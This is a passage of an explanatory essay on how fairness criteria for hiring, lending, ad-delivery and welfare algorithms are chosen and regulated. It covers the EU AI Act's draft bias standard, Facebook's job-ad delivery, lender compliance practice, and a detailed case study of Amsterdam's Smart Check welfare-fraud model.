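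In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, New York and Illinois, published guidance that disparate-impact liability still applies. They argue that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress has passed, and they warn employers that their states intend to keep enforcing the older rules. Like the Justice Department's opinion, the guidance is not a court ruling.

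An employer that stops checking its classifier for disparate impact could still lose a private or state case. If it checks and finds a gap, it has created evidence that a claimant could use, and if it closes the gap by favouring a group, it risks a claim from people outside that group.

### The EU's AI Act and its draft standard on bias

The EU's AI Act classifies many systems used in employment, credit, education and welfare as high-risk. Article 10 requires companies that develop these systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It doesn't specify a fairness metric.

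The Act leaves such details to technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The most relevant is prEN 18283, a draft on testing for bias that opened for public comment in October 2026. The opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the draft as accepting that a system cannot do best on every metric at once. Developers first have to identify the groups at risk, starting with the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. They then choose a metric for each risk, justify the choice and set their tolerance for error before they test. They record all this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

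Under such a standard, the same system could pass or fail depending on who sells it. Suppose two developers sell the hiring classifier, and both set a tolerance of five percentage points. The first chooses equalized odds, measures no gap and passes, while the second chooses demographic parity, measures a gap of 18 points and fails. Both might justify their choice well, the first by arguing that the records of who is qualified are accurate and the second by arguing that they are not.

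Fixing the tolerance in advance stops a developer from setting it just wide enough for its own result to pass. It is less effective against a developer that already knows roughly how its system behaves and picks a metric that makes the system look good. Much will depend on how closely the authorities examine the justifications.

The draft requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. So a classifier could pass even if managers ignored most of the people it selected from group B.

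Napolitano's main criticism is that the people affected never see how the developer chose to measure fairness. EU law gives them some rights to an explanation of an automated decision, but no right to know in advance which metric the developer chose, why, or how large a gap it considers acceptable. Only the developer and the authorities see the bias profile. Most developers of high-risk systems also assess their own products without an outside audit, and can themselves declare that a system is not high-risk.

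People may then discover discrimination only if they look for it. A case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, reached the EU's highest court because a person who had been refused credit challenged the decision. Job applicants excluded by a badly chosen threshold may not know they have anything to challenge. Publishing bias profiles would let outsiders dispute the choice of metric, but to check the results, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, they would still need data on individual decisions.

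### Who sees a job advertisement?

Discrimination law can apply to recommender systems as well as classifiers. The campaign group Global Witness investigated which Facebook users saw job advertisements that did not target either sex. In France, women made up 93% of viewers of an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of viewers of one for mechanics. If equal numbers of men and women use the site, women were about 13 times as likely as men to see the first advertisement, and men were almost 16 times as likely as women to see the second.

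In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory, and in October France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion. Napolitano notes that researchers had found similar patterns in Germany, Switzerland and the United States.

Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision. It had told the regulator that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand would advertise in a sports magazine. This is an argument for distributing exposure by relevance, measured by users' interest.

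Even if Meta's predictions of interest are accurate, they may not justify gaps this large. Suppose women were three times as likely as men to click on the advertisement for teachers. If exposure were proportional to relevance, the audience would be 75% female. But if the system showed the advertisement only to the people most likely to click, the audience could be almost entirely female. Choosing the most relevant first can greatly widen a moderate difference, as with Singh and Joachims's job applicants.

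The comparison with magazines is also weak because a man can buy a gardening magazine if he wants one, but he cannot click on a job advertisement he never sees. The system may then treat his lack of clicks as a lack of interest, which would make it even less likely to show him the next one.

The two decisions imply that predicted interest is not a complete defence when the items are jobs, but they leave open how evenly the ads must be delivered. If 93% is too many, a platform still has to work out whether 75% would be lawful, and whether to compare all its users or only those looking for work. The AI Act may make that choice more formal, because its list of high-risk uses includes placing targeted job advertisements.

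Discrimination law does not cover most recommendations. A music service, for example, is unlikely to break it by showing a folk song to more women than men. The EU's Digital Markets Act protects sellers from platforms that compete with them. It forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies, and requires them to apply fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking, but it does not specify whether sellers should get equal exposure or exposure in proportion to relevance.

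## How do organisations choose a criterion in practice?

Laws seldom name a fairness criterion, so the choice is usually left to the people who build or run the system. They get little help from published research, and many never choose a criterion.

### Researchers and developers

*Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a survey of 157 papers by Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues, found that most did not state the moral claim behind their measure or who was making it. Researchers typically assumed that someone had already defined fairness and designed an algorithm to score well. For example, several papers count a list of films as fairer if it includes less popular ones, although a film may be unpopular because it isn't very good. Others try to close the gap in recommendation quality between very active users and the rest. Active users get better recommendations partly because they let the system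 learn more about them, so making their lists worse could itself be unfair.

Nearly all the experiments in the 83 technical papers surveyed used stored data. Six papers involved human participants, and three tested a system in real use. In a study of job recommendations mentioned in the survey, removing bias did not reduce accuracy, but participants preferred the original recommendations. Stored data alone could not have revealed that preference, although the preference doesn't prove that the original system was fairer.

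Developers are often even less formal. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners. Three used explicit fairness metrics, and 11 used ordinary performance measures as a proxy for fairness. These measures can miss large differences between groups. In the hiring example, the classifier is correct for 80% of the applicants in each group, so comparing accuracy would not reveal the gaps in selection rate and positive predictive value.

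The choice also depends on who makes it. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants without AI expertise chose counterfactual fairness most often (31 times), followed by criteria they had invented (28) and equal opportunity (20). AI experts more often choose group measures such as demographic parity, which are easier to apply and common in legal compliance. Smith uses the term "pragmatic fairness" for the process of getting from business constraints to an evaluation that is imperfect but good enough. Much of what companies do fits this description, but someone still has to decide what is good enough and for whom.

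### Fifty years of practice in lending

US law has barred lenders from discriminating since the 1970s, and lenders have used scoring systems for most of that time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders comply. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for compliance.

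The teams first rate each model by how directly it affects customers. They then review its features, often sorting them into a red list of forbidden features, a yellow list of those that need more analysis and a green list of those with a clear link to creditworthiness. They also test the riskiest models for disparate impact. Lenders often don't know their customers' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses.

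Lenders use different tests. Some divide one group's approval rate by another's, and some compare average scores. One lender considers its model low-risk if the default rate predicted for each group matches that group's past rate. This check resembles Eva's base rate tracking, and it is easy to pass because a model can match a group's past rate by giving every member of the group the same score.

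Regulators had not told lenders which test to use, and one engineer said "there is no black and white, right or wrong, answer here".

If a model fails, many lenders look for an alternative that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most remove one feature at a time and retrain the model. A few build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance. Business managers make the final decision, and some modellers refuse to give up any performance. One interviewee complained that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it, but won't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

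Interviewees said they tested for fairness mainly because regulators regularly inspect lenders, and that lawsuits worried them less. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Most lenders tested only for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also covers other characteristics such as age.

### Decision trees and weights

Some researchers have turned the choice into a decision tree, a series of questions about the setting that leads to a metric. Well-known examples are the tree in Aequitas, a free auditing toolkit from the University of Chicago, and the Fairness Compass, by researchers at the insurer AXA. For recommenders, Kaya and Bogers describe a framework by Smith and others that leads practitioners to a category of metrics. Practitioners must then choose a metric within that category, and some of the available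 metrics have the flaws Rampisela found.

A simplified tree of four questions shows how the method applies to a real case, a model that the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation.

1. Should the groups have equal rates of investigation, or equal rates of mistakes? Someone who wants equal rates of investigation can stop here, with demographic parity.
2. Are the records reliable enough to identify mistakes? Amsterdam's came from earlier investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. Someone who distrusts them goes back to demographic parity.
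3. Does selection harm people or help them? Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, which suggests harm. But the city also hoped that early checks would save people from debts they would later have to repay.
4. If selection harms people, among whom should the mistakes be equally common?

The answers lead to different measures. The table shows the results for Amsterdam's first model, as reported in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

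| What should be equal | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged for investigation (demographic parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share with nothing to investigate among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

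The fourth question involves most of the moral judgement. Two reasonable users could agree on every fact about the model and still choose different criteria. One might think first of the honest applicant, who has a 44% chance of being investigated if non-Dutch and a 26% chance if Dutch, and choose the false positive rate. The other might think of the total burden of needless investigations on each community and choose the false positive share. A third user, who thinks an investigation should be equally well founded for everyone, would choose the criterion in the last row, by which Dutch applicants are worse off.

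Users could also disagree on the third question. The figures imply that the model found 44% of the Dutch applications that needed investigation and 59% of the non-Dutch ones. If an investigation really helped the applicant, the Dutch applicants would again have the stronger complaint.

Another approach is to blend criteria. Elzayn and Goldin mention a 2025 method by Zehlike and others that adjusts an algorithm according to the priorities its user sets for calibration and for balance (equal average scores among people with the same outcome). It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least change. Elzayn and Goldin's identity still applies to such a method. In the hiring example, the violations add up to 0.048, all from differences in what a decision means. With the same accuracy, an employer could at best aim for something like 0.024 from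 those differences and 0.024 from unequal error rates. The formula's weights determine how large a gap in error rates counts as 0.024, so an even split is not necessarily neutral. Organisations still have to choose their priorities, though blending lets them state those priorities precisely.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly and thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the share of its members with nothing to investigate, which in these data was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones. Even if the city had equalised the false positive shares perfectly, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have been about 1.3 times as likely to face an investigation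 as a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, in 2019. That year, a scandal broke over a national system that had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes the project. Caseworkers normally decide which applications go to investigators, and more than half of those investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped the model could select fewer applications and be right more often, saving €2.4 million a year.

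The city's developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. In May 2022 they tested it on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that they, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

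The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. Among applications that had not needed it, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between features common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation. Afterwards, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost equal.

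According to Lighthouse Reports, the repair substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents, a group the city had not checked, more often than other people, and that gap grew too. The theorems show that the gaps cannot all be zero when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can reduce several of them at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

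The people the model would assess had objected long before this. In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advise it on welfare. Their criticism led the city to drop some features, including age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The model was designed to detect serious errors as well as fraud, so there were more cases to find than that figure suggests. But the council objected to screening everyone, and no choice of metric could have resolved that objection. The city went ahead. A later city guide, openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, lists the council's "valuable input" as an example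 of involving citizens.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a more technical problem. Reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to migrant women, for example, and fixing that might leave it unfair to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

In 2023 the city ran a live pilot for a few months, and the model assessed nearly 1,600 applications.

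| Who was wrongly flagged more often? | First model | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Dutch |
| By sex | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding those that needed investigation. One likely reason for the extra flags is that over half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, especially for sex, which the reweighting had not targeted.

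Chance may have played a part. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the women and 8.2% of the men, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the women and 24.6% of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot which showed that "the algorithm contained enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks the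 model as out of use but still lists more equal treatment of groups among its advantages.

Applications went back to the caseworkers. In the earlier test, they had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model wrongly flagged in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The city had good reason to stop using a model that was no more effective than its staff, but it had not shown that this would treat applicants more fairly. It has promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

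### LinkedIn's candidate search

One of the three field tests in *Fairness in Recommender Systems* took place at LinkedIn. In 2019 Sahin Cem Geyik and others at the company published a method for reordering the candidates that recruiters see, and tested it on a random half of the recruiters who used LinkedIn's search tool.

LinkedIn aims for a minimum share of each gender near the top of the list, based on the gender mix of the candidates who match the search. Most people at Jobindex wanted something similar. LinkedIn reported that the method nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results without harming its business measures, and it extended the method to all recruiters who used the tool.

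The threefold increase shows that the method worked as intended, but not that recruiters hired more women. The target also depends on the recruiter's search terms, so it can preserve an earlier disadvantage if, for example, a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken experience.

LinkedIn's criterion was easier to meet than Amsterdam's. LinkedIn could count the women in a list before showing it, and move candidates until the list met the target. Amsterdam could identify a false positive only after someone had investigated the application, so a model that met the target on old cases could miss it on new ones. This is a practical reason to choose criteria that don't depend on the true outcome, but an organisation that chose one only because it was easy to meet would not have addressed whether it was fair.

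### Can a firm choose the test it already passes?

An organisation that chooses both the metric and the tolerance after seeing its results has a lot of freedom, as Amsterdam's figures show. Suppose a firm owned the city's first model and wanted to call it fair. If it allowed a gap of five percentage points, the model would pass on false positive share, where the gap is 4.0 points, but on no other measure in the table of results. If it instead required the lower figure to be at least 80% of the higher one, the model would fail on false positive share but pass on the false discovery rate, where the ratio is 0.84. The firm could reasonably defend either combination of metric and tolerance.

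Amsterdam, by contrast, treated a 30% difference on its own measure as a reason to change the model, and judged the pilot by the same measure. The interviews by Black and colleagues don't show that lenders choose their tests cynically. Most interviewees blamed the variation partly on unclear rules, and some wanted the regulator to set a number. The lack of rules also allowed a few teams to do more than the minimum. But if a lender requires only that predictions match past default rates, many ordinary models will pass.

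The simplest way to stop an organisation from changing its definition of fairness when the results disappoint is to fix one metric and its tolerance before testing, as the draft European standard would require for each risk. But problems that the metric doesn't measure can then go unnoticed. Amsterdam's measure would have looked almost perfect after the reweighting, even though the gap in the false discovery rate was growing and nobody at the city was checking the results for parents.

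Reporting many metrics makes such problems visible, but it also produces false alarms. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for eight ways of dividing applicants into groups. Four metrics for each would make 32 comparisons. If the model were fair and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would probably be one or two. A firm can also pick the results it likes from a long report and advertise those.

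The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong argues, as openresearch.amsterdam summarises, that choosing a fairness measure means choosing between competing values, so people should make the choice through political deliberation. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam city councillor, made a similar point about Smart Check. She thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Elected councillors heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Deliberation could have raised those questions in 2019, before the city had spent the money. But deliberation is slow, and it can end in disagreement or in a vague principle that developers interpret as they like.

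These approaches work better together because each covers a different weakness. Deliberation works best for deciding whether to build the system at all and whose mistakes matter most. Fixing the main metric and tolerance in advance then commits the organisation to that decision. Publishing the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for each group would let outsiders calculate every measure in the table, making it harder for the organisation to rely only on a favourable one. Amsterdam did this without releasing personal data. The journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real records and returned only totals. This method depends on the city reporting honestly and on reliable outcome data for people the model did not flag. For a recommender, the equivalent would be to publish exposure and estimated relevance for each group.

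A fairness criterion has little effect if nobody checks whether it is applied. Lenders told Black and colleagues that inspections made them test and search for alternatives, and that without inspections, a company could reject its fair lending team's advice for a tiny gain in accuracy. Since those interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which inspects many lenders, has removed disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination.
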